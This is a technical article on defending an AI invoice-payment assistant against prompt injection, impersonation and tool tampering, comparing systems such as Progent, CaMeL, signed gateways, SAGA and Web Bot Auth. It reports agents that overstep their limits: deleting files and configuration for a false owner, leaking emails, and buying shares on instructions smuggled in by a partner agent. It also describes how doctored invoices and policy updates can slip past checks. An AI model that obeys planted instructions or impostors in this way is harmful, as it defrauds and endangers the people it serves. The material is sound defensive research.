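A language model writes the first policy from Dana's request, before the assistant has read anything. The model doesn't yet have the supplier's account number, so it might allow a £1,840 payment to any account and tighten the rule later, or leave payments out for now.

After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, which could contain an attacker's text. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically when

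A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If P′ allows even one call that P didn't, somebody has to approve it. In practice, the "somebody" can be a person or a setting that accepts or refuses all such requests. The solver prevents a misled model from quietly adding permissions, but it can't judge whether the model has narrowed them correctly:

| Current policy | Proposed policy | Allows anything new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
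| £1,840 to any account | £1,840 to the account in the register | No | Takes effect automatically |
| £1,840 to any account | £1,840 to the account on the doctored invoice | No | Takes effect automatically |
| £1,840 to the account in the register | £1,840 to the account on the doctored invoice | Yes | Needs approval |
| No payments | £1,840 to the account on the doctored invoice | Yes | Needs approval |

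The second row follows from Progent's definition of a safe update. If the hidden text gets the assistant to skip the register, the policy model may write a new rule with the account number from the invoice. Because this rule is stricter than the old one, nobody has to approve it, even though it permits the payment the attacker wants.

The firm can prevent this with a fixed rule of its own, which Progent checks before the task's policy. The rule could forbid payments to any account that isn't in the supplier register, using a list of accounts copied from the register whenever it changes. It should be a "forbid" rule, because Progent skips the task's policy once a fixed rule allows a call. The assistant could still pay one supplier's invoice into another supplier's account unless the rules also match each account to a supplier.

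*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because generated updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses part of the second criticism, since a misled model can't add permissions without approval. The second row of the table shows the part it doesn't address.

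### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, workplace chat, travel and office tasks. The attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. They also tested it on ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios and five attack templates. The policy model, GPT-4o from 2024, and the models that ran the agents are now old.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
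|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist injection | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With GPT-4o, the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. With some other models, they completed slightly fewer when there was no attack. An older defence that removed whole tools did worse on both security and task completion. It ignored the arguments of tool calls, so it had to either block a tool that the task needed or allow every use of it.

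These results are good, but they are weak evidence that the solver works. To imitate a careless user, Progent accepted every proposed expansion in the main tests, so the solver couldn't prevent any of them, and the low attack rates depended on the policies GPT-4o wrote. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo attack rate to 2.5%. Attacks aimed at the policy model, such as planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

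With human review, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or add a malicious address, and a tired reviewer may make those mistakes.

They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. This is reasonable, but the doctored invoice similarly leads the agent to use a permitted tool with a wrong detail, so the 1.0% is a poor guide to how often this fraud would succeed.

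A low attack success rate may also mean that the model ignored the attacks, leaving the defence nothing to block. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) ran live models on AgentDojo tasks and warns that a model may never attempt the action a given injection asks for. Meng and colleagues found the same problem with WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. Without any defence, its attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried.

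They therefore tested ceLLMate with 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing code. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and adding the attacker's login keys, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is better evidence that the check works, because the result doesn't depend on whether the attack fools a model. But every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test doesn't measure misuse of permitted actions.

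### CaMeL's fixed plan and labelled values

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't record where they came from. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, does. According to Zhou and Zhang, it separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan line by line, to track how each value depends on others. For Dana's payment, it would work like this:

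1. A planning model receives Dana's request but not the contents of the mailbox. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs a detail from the invoice, a second model reads the text and returns the detail. This model can't call tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin, such as Dana's request, the mailbox or the register.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the firm's policy and refuses the call if they break it.

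The plan might be:

```
invoice   = find_invoice(supplier, 1840)
reference = extract(invoice, "invoice number")
record    = look_up_supplier(supplier)
prepare_payment(1840, record.account, reference)
```

The hidden text can't make this program skip the register look-up, because the planning model wrote that step into the plan before the invoice was opened. The second model might follow the hidden text and return a false invoice number, but the money would still go to the supplier.

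However, the planning model might reasonably have written a plan that takes the account number from the invoice, since people often pay invoices that way. An attacker could then redirect the payment without hidden instructions, just by printing a different account number on the invoice, and the program would still run as planned. The labels stop this payment because the account number is labeled "mailbox" and the firm's policy accepts only account numbers from the register.

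A value calculated from others inherits all their origins. If O(x) is the set of origins of x, then

O(f(x, y)) = O(x) ∪ O(y).

If the second model used both the supplier's record and the invoice to decide which account looked more recent, its answer would have both origins. The interpreter would refuse the payment even if the answer were right.

The two systems respond differently to the same events:

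| Event | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text says to skip the register | The assistant's model may obey | The plan doesn't change |
| The assistant tries to pay £1,840 to the account on the invoice | Refuses if the rule names the register's account | Refuses if the policy requires an account from the register |
| Nobody has written a rule about the account | Allows the payment if another rule permits the amount | Allows the payment if the plan uses the invoice's account |
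| Dana asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests | Can add permissions after approval | Can't plan the steps, because the planning model never reads the email |

The last row shows the main drawback of a fixed plan. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, such as paying a known invoice, better than open-ended work. Shi and colleagues, who offer Progent as an alternative, report that CaMeL reduces task completion and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

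CaMeL doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a firm could use it with a model that another company hosts. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python. In Python, a variable can change type, and an error can change which code runs next. These features make it hard to prove in advance how data will flow, so the paper recommends a stricter language.

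Information-flow policies also need controlled exceptions. If the supplier really has changed banks, Dana can record the new account in the register after confirming the change. This is endorsement, in which an authorised decision lets less trusted data influence a protected action. A second kind of exception, declassification, permits the release of restricted data. For example, the firm may tell a supplier when it will be paid, although the payment schedule is normally confidential. Without such exceptions the system would block legitimate work, but an attacker can try to trigger any of them.

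### Systems related to CaMeL

Zhou and Zhang's 2026 survey describes several systems that apply similar ideas in other settings. Fides labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality throughout the agent's loop. ACE first makes an abstract plan, then checks that the detailed version respects its limits on data flow. Multi-CaMeL connects several agents through two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data from tools, so that one agent's data can't become another's instructions.

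LLMbda provides a mathematical model of how labels pass through conversations and generated code. Its machine-checked proofs establish a limit on how much a change in protected input can affect what an outsider observes. This limit holds for a real agent only if the agent behaves as the model assumes.

Extending CaMeL to agents that use a screen has been harder. Meng and colleagues discuss a version by Foerster and colleagues in which the agent observes the screen, verifies what it sees and then acts. An attacker can still alter the page so that the agent follows the wrong branch of a valid plan. If the plan is "if the invoice is unpaid, pay it", a false "unpaid" notice could cause a second payment without adding a step to the plan.

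### Labels and descriptions that are wrong

CaMeL and Progent would both stop the doctored invoice if their rules required payment to the account listed in the register. This works only if the register can be trusted. If another program automatically copies new bank details from invoices into the register, the attacker's account number changes its label from "mailbox" to "register", and both CaMeL and Progent's rule would allow the payment. The firm should therefore either let only a person who has confirmed the change edit an account number, or keep the original label on the copied value.

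AC4A relies on the application to report which resources a call uses, and that report can be wrong. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, a calendar function reports that a call needs access to January, but the call reads events until the middle of February. AC4A correctly checks the permission for January, but the agent also sees the first two weeks of February.

A tool can also change without changing its name or its arguments. If the supplier look-up service starts sending each query to an outside analytics company, the assistant's call looks the same as before. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. If P is the set of effects the approved policy permits, and E is the set of effects the controls actually allow, the requirement is

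E ⊆ P.

A contract that omits the analytics company makes E look smaller than it is. The firm can limit this risk by running the look-up service in a container that blocks connections to new addresses. This only works for services on the firm's own machines. If another company hosts the service, the firm has to rely on that company's account of what the service does.

### When the target changes after the check

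A check that was correct when it ran may be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the assistant pays "payee 31", an entry at the bank that holds the supplier's account number. At 10:00, Progent confirms that payee 31 is the right supplier. At 10:01, somebody changes the account number in that entry. At 10:02, the bank prepares the payment to the new account, although the tool call hasn't changed.

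It is safer to put the account number itself in the payment instruction and have the bank compare it with the approved number just before it releases the money. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, which applies this principle more generally. The system identifies the exact object before deciding whether to allow access, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

A similar gap arises when a web page is slow to update. An agent might increase the quantity in a shopping basket and place the order before the page has updated the total. ceLLMate would then compare the old total with the limit. Its prototype slows rapid changes so the page can catch up. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a full solution needs support from the website, and note that Amazon already disables its checkout button until the total is correct.

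When a server starts, AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the permitted websites and allows connections to those addresses. If a permitted site later moves to a new address, the container blocks legitimate traffic to it. If an attacker's site shares an address with a permitted one, as can happen at large hosting companies, an address rule alone can't allow the permitted site and block the attacker's.

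### Harm from permitted calls

An agent can cause harm even when each of its actions is allowed. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent check out a basket worth less than $50. The agent could buy two $49 baskets, spending $98 without breaking the rule. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting matching requests and allowing only one.

A sequence of tool calls can also leak data. The assistant is allowed to read any supplier's record and to prepare a payment with a reference of its choice. An attacker could use hidden text to make it put another supplier's bank details in the reference, which the recipient will see. Both calls are permitted, and the amount and account can both be correct. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* identifies this as a general limit of permissions that apply to one call at a time, because they can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary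 argument to an authorised destination.

Labels can close this gap. They would mark the reference as containing data from another supplier's record, and the interpreter could then block it from being sent. Progent could instead require the reference to match a pattern, such as "INV" followed by six digits. This is simpler, but it would reject references from suppliers who number their invoices differently. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found the same trade-off in its tests: strict permissions sometimes constrained legitimate variation in the arguments.

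Other systems check the history of a task. Zhou and Zhang describe SEAgent, which looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions, and VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. Dana's firm could use such a check to require a register look-up before every payment. But a history check covers only the calls it observes, so if one agent reads the records through the gateway and another prepares payments from someone's laptop, neither history contains the whole sequence.

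Limits that several agents share need a running total. If the system checks two payments at the same moment, it can approve both and exceed the limit. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. If the firm's daily limit is £5,000 and two agents each want to prepare a £3,000 payment, the first reserves £3,000, leaving £2,000, and the system refuses the second.

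The reservation should remain if the bank's reply does not arrive. The payment may have gone through, so releasing the £3,000 after a timeout would let another agent spend it again. The firm should ask the bank what happened to the original payment and release the money only if the bank confirms that the payment failed.

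## Checking that users, tools and other agents are who they claim to be

A rule that limits the assistant to one payment of £1,840 protects the firm only if Dana really asked for the payment. The assistant also receives emails, automatic triggers, tool results and messages from other agents, and an impostor could have sent any of them. The firm needs to decide in advance how it will verify each sender's identity and what that sender may authorise.

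### Four questions for every input

The program around the model should answer four questions about anything that instructs or informs the assistant:

1. Through which channel did it arrive?
2. Who does it claim to be from?
3. What proves that, apart from the text itself?
4. What may that party authorise?

| Input | Channel | Claimed source | Proof | What the source may authorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
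| Chat message | The firm's chat service | Dana | The permanent ID of her signed-in account | A task within her limits |
| Email | The invoice mailbox | A supplier, or Dana | At best, a signature from the sender's mail domain | Nothing |
| Web trigger | A web address that starts the assistant | The firm's mail system | A signature made with a key that only the mail system and the assistant's program hold | The start of one fixed routine |
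| Tool result | A connection to the register's server | The supplier register | The server's certificate and a signed tool definition | Nothing, though it supplies the account number |
| Message from another agent | A connection between the two agents | The checking agent | The agent's own credential and a token that names Dana | Only what the token allows |

The sender of a message can't authorise anything unless there is proof of who they are. The assistant can still read the message and use it as a reason to check something. For example, an email about a supplier's new bank account might prompt someone to ring the supplier, but the email can't authorise a change to the supplier register.

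This caution applies even to signed email. The DKIM standard lets an organisation's mail server sign outgoing messages, and a valid signature shows which domain sent the message. But an attacker can register a domain that looks like the supplier's and sign correctly from there, or steal Dana's password and send mail from her real account. Email is therefore suitable for delivering an invoice but not for ordering a payment.

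A signature on a web trigger stops strangers from starting the assistant, which matters because Arrakis found unsecured triggers on more than a fifth of the agents it examined. The signature should cover the trigger's content, the time and a unique number, so that nobody can alter the trigger or resend it later. The signature doesn't show whether the invoice that set off the trigger is genuine.

### An email address as proof of identity

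In October 2025, the security vendor AppOmni found a serious flaw in the identity checks of ServiceNow, whose software many firms use to run help desks and other internal services. An outsider without an account could give instructions to a customer's AI agents while posing as any of that customer's users. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-12420.

Several safeguards failed together:

- **Identifying the calling program.** Outside chat programs and agents proved themselves to ServiceNow with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could use it with all of them.
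- **Identifying the person.** ServiceNow linked the outside caller to a user's account on the strength of an email address. It didn't ask for a password or a second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app.
- **Confirming the action.** The agent in AppOmni's demonstration asked for confirmation before it made changes. It accepted the answer through the same conversation, so the impostor could confirm in the user's name.
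- **Limiting the agent.** ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. It could run even if the customer had never deployed it to a chat channel.

AppOmni's demonstration ended with the agent creating a new administrator account at the request of a user whom the platform had misidentified. This did not require tricking the language model. A prompt filter would have had little to detect, since administrators legitimately ask for new accounts.

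AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and a week later, on 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged them to do so in its *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026), published the day after ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026.

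ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, according to *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. NVD had not added its own score. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. GCVE, another vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none". These reports are reassuring but don't rule out exploitation, because ServiceNow processed an impostor's requests under the real user's identity, and those requests might not have stood out in the logs.

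A separate secret for each customer would have been safer, but an outsider with a leaked secret could still have posed as anyone at that customer. AppOmni argues that requiring a second factor when accounts are linked would have stopped the impersonation. It warns that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts must also perform the check. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, so its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability to date calls for some caution, but its advice is sound for any product that connects a chat service to agents. Before Dana's firm connects the assistant to its chat service, it should ask the vendor what proof of identity a caller must give besides an email address.

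### Agents that obeyed a false owner

In the ServiceNow case, the identity check failed before any model was involved. Many agents rely on the model itself to decide whether people are who they claim to be. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and wide control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and each had a human owner. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. The table includes one test from after that period.

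| What the researcher did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher | Noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong, and refused |
| Used the same display name in a new private channel | Accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access |
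| Posed as the owner and reported an invented emergency about a named person | Emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond |
| Emailed two agents as their owner, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts | Both refused |

Discord keeps the same user ID when someone changes their display name, so the agent could have detected the impostor in both channels by comparing IDs. It compared them in one channel but not in the other, where it had no record of the earlier suspicious requests. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. Ordinary code that compares the IDs before the model sees the message would be more reliable, because it would run in every channel.

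The refusals were less impressive than they look because the agents checked the claim that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account by asking that same account. A thief would have given the same reassuring answer. The agents also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have recovered control. Dana's firm should choose a second way to check such claims in advance, such as calling the assistant's deputy owner on a known number.

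Several researchers tried to pose as an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded. Some researchers didn't need to impersonate anyone. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine, after he claimed to be in a hurry. Shapira and colleagues chose their cases to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how often they occur.

Other experiments measured rates, though in narrower situations. In *ClawSafety* (2026), agents leaked planted secrets in all 40 trials when the sender of a malicious email had a known colleague's name. When the workspace identified colleagues only by job title, the same malicious content led to leaks in 19 trials. A familiar name made the attack much more effective, and it is one of the easiest things for an attacker to copy.

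*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested injected text that imitates a message from the user. One attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The models would normally do the requested tasks for a real user, so the results show confusion about the source, not a willingness to cause harm.

An attacker may not need to claim false authority to make an agent follow a planted instruction. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted a forged notice in an agent's memory that contained an order to delete files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial, although another memory record contained an instruction to preserve the files. In a related test, all ten models also obeyed a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Much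 of the danger therefore came from the models' readiness to act on anything in memory.

Leong's 100% is a worst case, because the agent's instructions told it to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 models, the average rate ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%, depending on which deletion calls counted. Leong also withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper. The results still support the precaution that nothing in an agent's memory should count as authorisation, whoever the record is attributed to.

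A firm shouldn't let a model decide what counts as proof of identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), every assistant rejected a user who simply claimed to be its developer, but the assistants' behaviour varied widely when the user asked them to devise their own test of the claim. One that accepted the claim still refused to reveal keys and other secrets, but a firm shouldn't rely on such refusals.

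### Signing each message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks the sender of every message outside the model. With a keyed hash H like the one in a macaroon, it would work like this for Dana:

1. Dana's chat program has a secret key k. It calculates s = H(k, user, session, message fingerprint, unique number, time) and sends s with her message.
2. The gateway has a copy of the key and repeats the calculation. It rejects the message if the result differs, if the time is more than 300 seconds out or if someone has already used the unique number.
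3. If everything matches, the gateway records Dana as the session's active user and gives her message an identifier. It rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
4. The assistant must attach this identifier to every tool call. The gateway looks up what Dana may do and allows or refuses the call.

An email signed "Dana" can't change the active user, because its author doesn't have her key. The assistant must not have the key either.

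Kodathala tested 15 models without the gateway on eight attacks based on *Agents of Chaos*. The models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive one refused only half. With the gateway, none of the attacks succeeded. Eight attacks are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a more expensive model doesn't always have better judgement about who is asking.

The gateway has two important gaps. First, in tests with two agent programs, the model used the program's built-in tools and bypassed the gateway, so the firm must disable any built-in tool that duplicates one behind the gateway. Second, the signature doesn't stop the doctored invoice, because Dana did ask for the payment. In a separate banking test, the gateway's rules blocked all seven calls that attackers had prompted, but they also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

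Leong found a similar limit with signed memory records. A checking program outside the model rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. This was expected, because the checks follow fixed rules and the attackers didn't adapt to them. But when the instruction came from a party with a valid token, the agent deleted files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. The checking program could not determine whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

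### Look-alike tools and altered definitions

A look-alike server can impersonate the supplier register if the assistant's program looks for tools by name. The firm should choose the server itself, record its exact address and key, and prevent the assistant from adding other servers.

Public registries, where developers publish packages and tools, are a poor source of proof. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes an agent that read in one package's entry that a competing package was frozen, and treated the rival's claim as fact. Telling the model who had made the claim didn't solve the problem. The paper therefore proposes using a program to check whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a given subject. Publishers would be allowed to describe their own packages but not to declare other publishers' packages frozen.

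A genuine tool can also change after a firm has approved it. According to Kodathala, the package postmark-mcp had 15 clean releases before its publisher added code that secretly sent users' emails elsewhere. A firm that had approved one of the clean releases and installed updates automatically would have received the malicious one without another review.

Instructions stored outside the firm's control carry the same risk. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and save a link to the document in the agent's memory. The researcher could still edit the document without changing the link, and later added "holidays" with special rules. The agent followed these rules, trying to make other agents shut down and removing people from the chat server.

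The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposal for detecting changes to tools. According to Zhou and Zhang, the provider signs a versioned definition of each tool, which establishes the tool's identity and declares the permissions it needs. Dana's firm could use such a definition for the register look-up as follows:

1. The firm obtains the provider's public key through a route it trusts, such as the contract, and not from the tool itself.
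2. The assistant's program checks the signature. An administrator reviews the description, inputs and permissions, and the program stores a fingerprint of the approved version.
3. Each time the program connects, it compares the current definition with the fingerprint. If anything differs, it refuses to use the tool until someone has reviewed the new version.

This would catch a look-up tool that gained permission to edit records, as well as a hidden instruction added to its description. Signatures help much less when the definition stays the same:

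| Event | Would the check catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A look-alike server copies the tool's name | Yes, because it can't sign with the provider's key | Choosing the server by address |
| The provider adds a permission | Yes, as a new version | A reviewer who compares it with the task |
| New code copies data to an outsider under the same definition | No | Fixing the version of the code, and blocking unknown network addresses |
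| The provider was dishonest from the start | No, because its signature is valid | Reviewing the code and limiting what the tool can reach |
| The register contains the wrong account number | No | Confirming changes with the supplier |

A check of the definition alone could have missed the postmark-mcp change, because a tool can keep the description "sends an email" while also sending a copy to someone else. Fixing the package's version and checking a fingerprint of its code would have kept a firm on a clean release until somebody reviewed the next one. A firm can't do this when another company hosts the tool. ETDI also depends on other systems for enforcement. Zhou and Zhang note that the services themselves must apply the permission limits that a definition declares.

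### Authentication between agents

Suppose a supplier's billing agent sends the assistant a question about when the firm will pay an invoice. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives the two agents a common way to find each other and exchange messages. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, web address and accepted login methods.

The assistant's program would normally fetch the card over an encrypted connection from the supplier's web domain. The domain's certificate shows that the card came from whoever controls that domain. The card can also carry a digital signature, which helps when the program gets the card from a directory instead, but A2A doesn't require one. When one agent calls the other, it authenticates with a method listed in the card, such as an OAuth token.

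Knowing where the card came from doesn't prove that its description of the agent is true. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) notes that programs that choose between agents trust such descriptions without checking them, and cites work in which forged cards changed which agent the programs chose. The firm should therefore keep a list of suppliers' domains from its contracts and let the assistant contact only agents at those domains.

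Two agents can also identify each other through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect. Otsuka and colleagues consider this not enough on its own. They describe a proposal called AIMS, whose credentials also bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. They add that an agent's behaviour can't prove its identity, because the same prompt may produce different actions.

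Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, give users control over which agents may contact theirs. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) explains how the design works. For the supplier's agent, the steps would be:

1. Dana's firm registers the assistant with a central service called the Provider. It adds a contact policy that names the agents that may contact the assistant and for how long.
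2. The supplier's agent asks the Provider for the assistant. The Provider checks the policy and, if it allows the contact, supplies a key that works once.
3. The supplier's agent uses the key to contact the assistant, which creates an access token for that agent alone. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The supplier's agent sends the token with each request. When the token runs out, it must return to the Provider for a new key.

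Permission to make contact is separate from permission for later requests. The firm's policy might let the supplier's agent make contact for a year, while each token allows 20 requests in one day. If the agent tries to send hundreds of questions, its token stops working after 20. If the firm removes the supplier from its policy, the agent can't get another key, although its current token may work until it expires.

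Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents in several locations and reported little delay and no loss of task performance. However, a compromised Provider could admit agents that the policy excludes. Limiting the number of requests also doesn't restrict what an agent can ask for, so the firm still needs a rule that lets the supplier's agent ask only about the supplier's own invoices.

### When an authenticated partner misbehaves

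Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes how a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its replies, and the financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares without permission, while the user saw only a news summary.

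Better authentication would not have prevented this, because the research agent was the financial assistant's intended partner. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, lists signed credentials among the defences, but the other defences he lists fit this case better. The program can compare each action with the user's original request, show the user every tool call, and ask for approval through a channel that the agents can't use. A request for market news gives no reason to buy shares, so ordinary code could refuse the purchase.

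The assistant should treat a partner agent's reply as information, just as it treats an email. If the checking agent answers "the account matches, now raise the payment to £2,840", the assistant may use the confirmation that the account matches, but the instruction to raise the payment has no effect if the bank's limit is still £1,840.

Agents inside one firm can cause the same problem. According to CyberScoop, AppOmni also found that ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. A user with few permissions could plant text that a more privileged user's agent later read, and that agent could then recruit more powerful agents. ServiceNow said it had designed the feature to work this way, and it clarified its documentation. A firm can reduce the risk by separating agents with different jobs and requiring human supervision for the powerful ones.

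In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when another agent passes on a claim of approval. When the proof attached to the claim was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool verified the proofs itself and carried out none of these requests. But in a separate test, a false claim could pass if it had a valid proof from a compromised signer, because the tool could not check the underlying facts.

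Telling a model that a source is authenticated didn't help it separate true claims from false ones. In one experiment, labeling a source as authenticated made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims, with similar increases for true ones. In a later experiment with a different label, Nemotron became much less likely to act on both. The program should therefore use proof of authentication to decide which actions to allow, not just pass it to the model as advice.

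Requiring several signatures makes a false approval harder to obtain. If Q is any group of people whose signatures are enough to approve an action, the number of signers an attacker must compromise is

κ = min |Q|,

the size of the smallest such group. Suppose the firm lets the assistant use a supplier's new bank account only after two of three people have signed the change: Dana, the head of accounts payable and the treasurer. Then κ is 2, and an attacker who controls only Dana's credential can't approve the change. This assumes that the signers keep their credentials separately and that honest signers check the facts before they sign. If Dana keeps the treasurer's key on her laptop, one theft is enough. An emergency rule that lets one administrator approve the change alone also reduces κ to 1.

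## Letting websites and merchants recognise an agent

The firm can check who sends instructions to its assistant. When the assistant visits a website, the site has to work out whether the visitor is Dana, her assistant or a thief.

### Agents in a logged-in browser

Suppose a supplier keeps its invoices on a web portal and Dana signs in with her password. The portal gives her browser a session cookie, a credential that the browser sends with every later request. If the assistant controls that browser, its requests carry the same cookie and come from the same computer and internet address, so they look like Dana's to the portal.

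Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that works this way. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes a court's description of it. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser then carries out those instructions.

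A site can try to detect agents by looking for unusually fast or regular clicks. But an agent can slow down, and a person who uses accessibility software may look automated. NIST says that companies serving consumers have little or no control over how an agent identifies itself. They may also struggle to tell it from a person, it says, especially if the user has shared a password with the agent.

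A website can't rely on the browser name sent with each request, because any program can send a false one. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), even an honest agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Internet addresses are better evidence, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, so an address may identify only the cloud provider. An agent could share a secret with each site, but this is impractical with more than a few sites.

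### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth gives a site a name it can verify. It uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. The Web Bot Auth document is an IETF working-group draft by Meunier of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, and Major of Google. It was last updated on 1 September 2026 and is not yet a standard.

If Dana's firm used it at the supplier's portal, the steps would be:

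1. The firm creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own web domain and gives the assistant's program the use of the private key.
2. When the assistant requests an invoice, its program signs the portal's name and the address of the published key. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The program sends the request with three extra fields, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the key's address.
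4. The portal fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature and expiry time.
5. If both are valid, the portal records the key's address as the visitor's name and decides whether to admit, slow down or refuse the request.

The address serves as the name so that the firm can replace its key and still be recognised. The portal must therefore look up the address and the key together. Suppose an attacker visits under his own domain and the portal stores his key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives the firm's address. A portal that checked only whether it had stored the key would accept the signature and record the firm as the visitor. The firm couldn't stop this by changing its key, because the portal would never fetch the new one.

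Signatures also let a site estimate how often visitors impersonate an agent. Suppose an agent's operator signs all its traffic, and the site receives 10,000 requests under that agent's name, of which 9,200 have valid signatures. At most 8% of the requests are impersonations. The true share may be lower, because a faulty program or proxy can invalidate the signature on a genuine request.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. As with signed email, a fraudster can sign correctly from a look-alike domain and register another if sites block it. The assistant could also sign a request that Dana never made.

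Signing is also voluntary, so Web Bot Auth helps websites recognise agents that sign their requests, but an unsigned request may still come from an agent. For an agent in Dana's own browser, the browser's maker would have to sign the requests that the agent triggers and leave the ones she makes herself unsigned.

### What a copied signature can do

Replay means resending a copy of a genuine message. A Web Bot Auth signature must cover at least the site's name and the key's address. If it covers nothing else, it works for any page on that site, with any content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If the assistant signs a request at 10:00 and the signature ends up in a log, someone who reads the log at 14:00 could attach it to a request to change the firm's contact details. The thief would still need a valid login, but the portal would record the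 change as made by the firm's agent.

The firm can reduce this risk by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What someone with a copy can do before it expires |
|---|---|
| The site's name | Send any request to that site |
| Also the type of request and the page | Send the same type of request to the same page, with different content |
| Also a fingerprint of the content | Repeat the identical request |
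| Also a number that the site accepts only once | Nothing, if the first request has already arrived |

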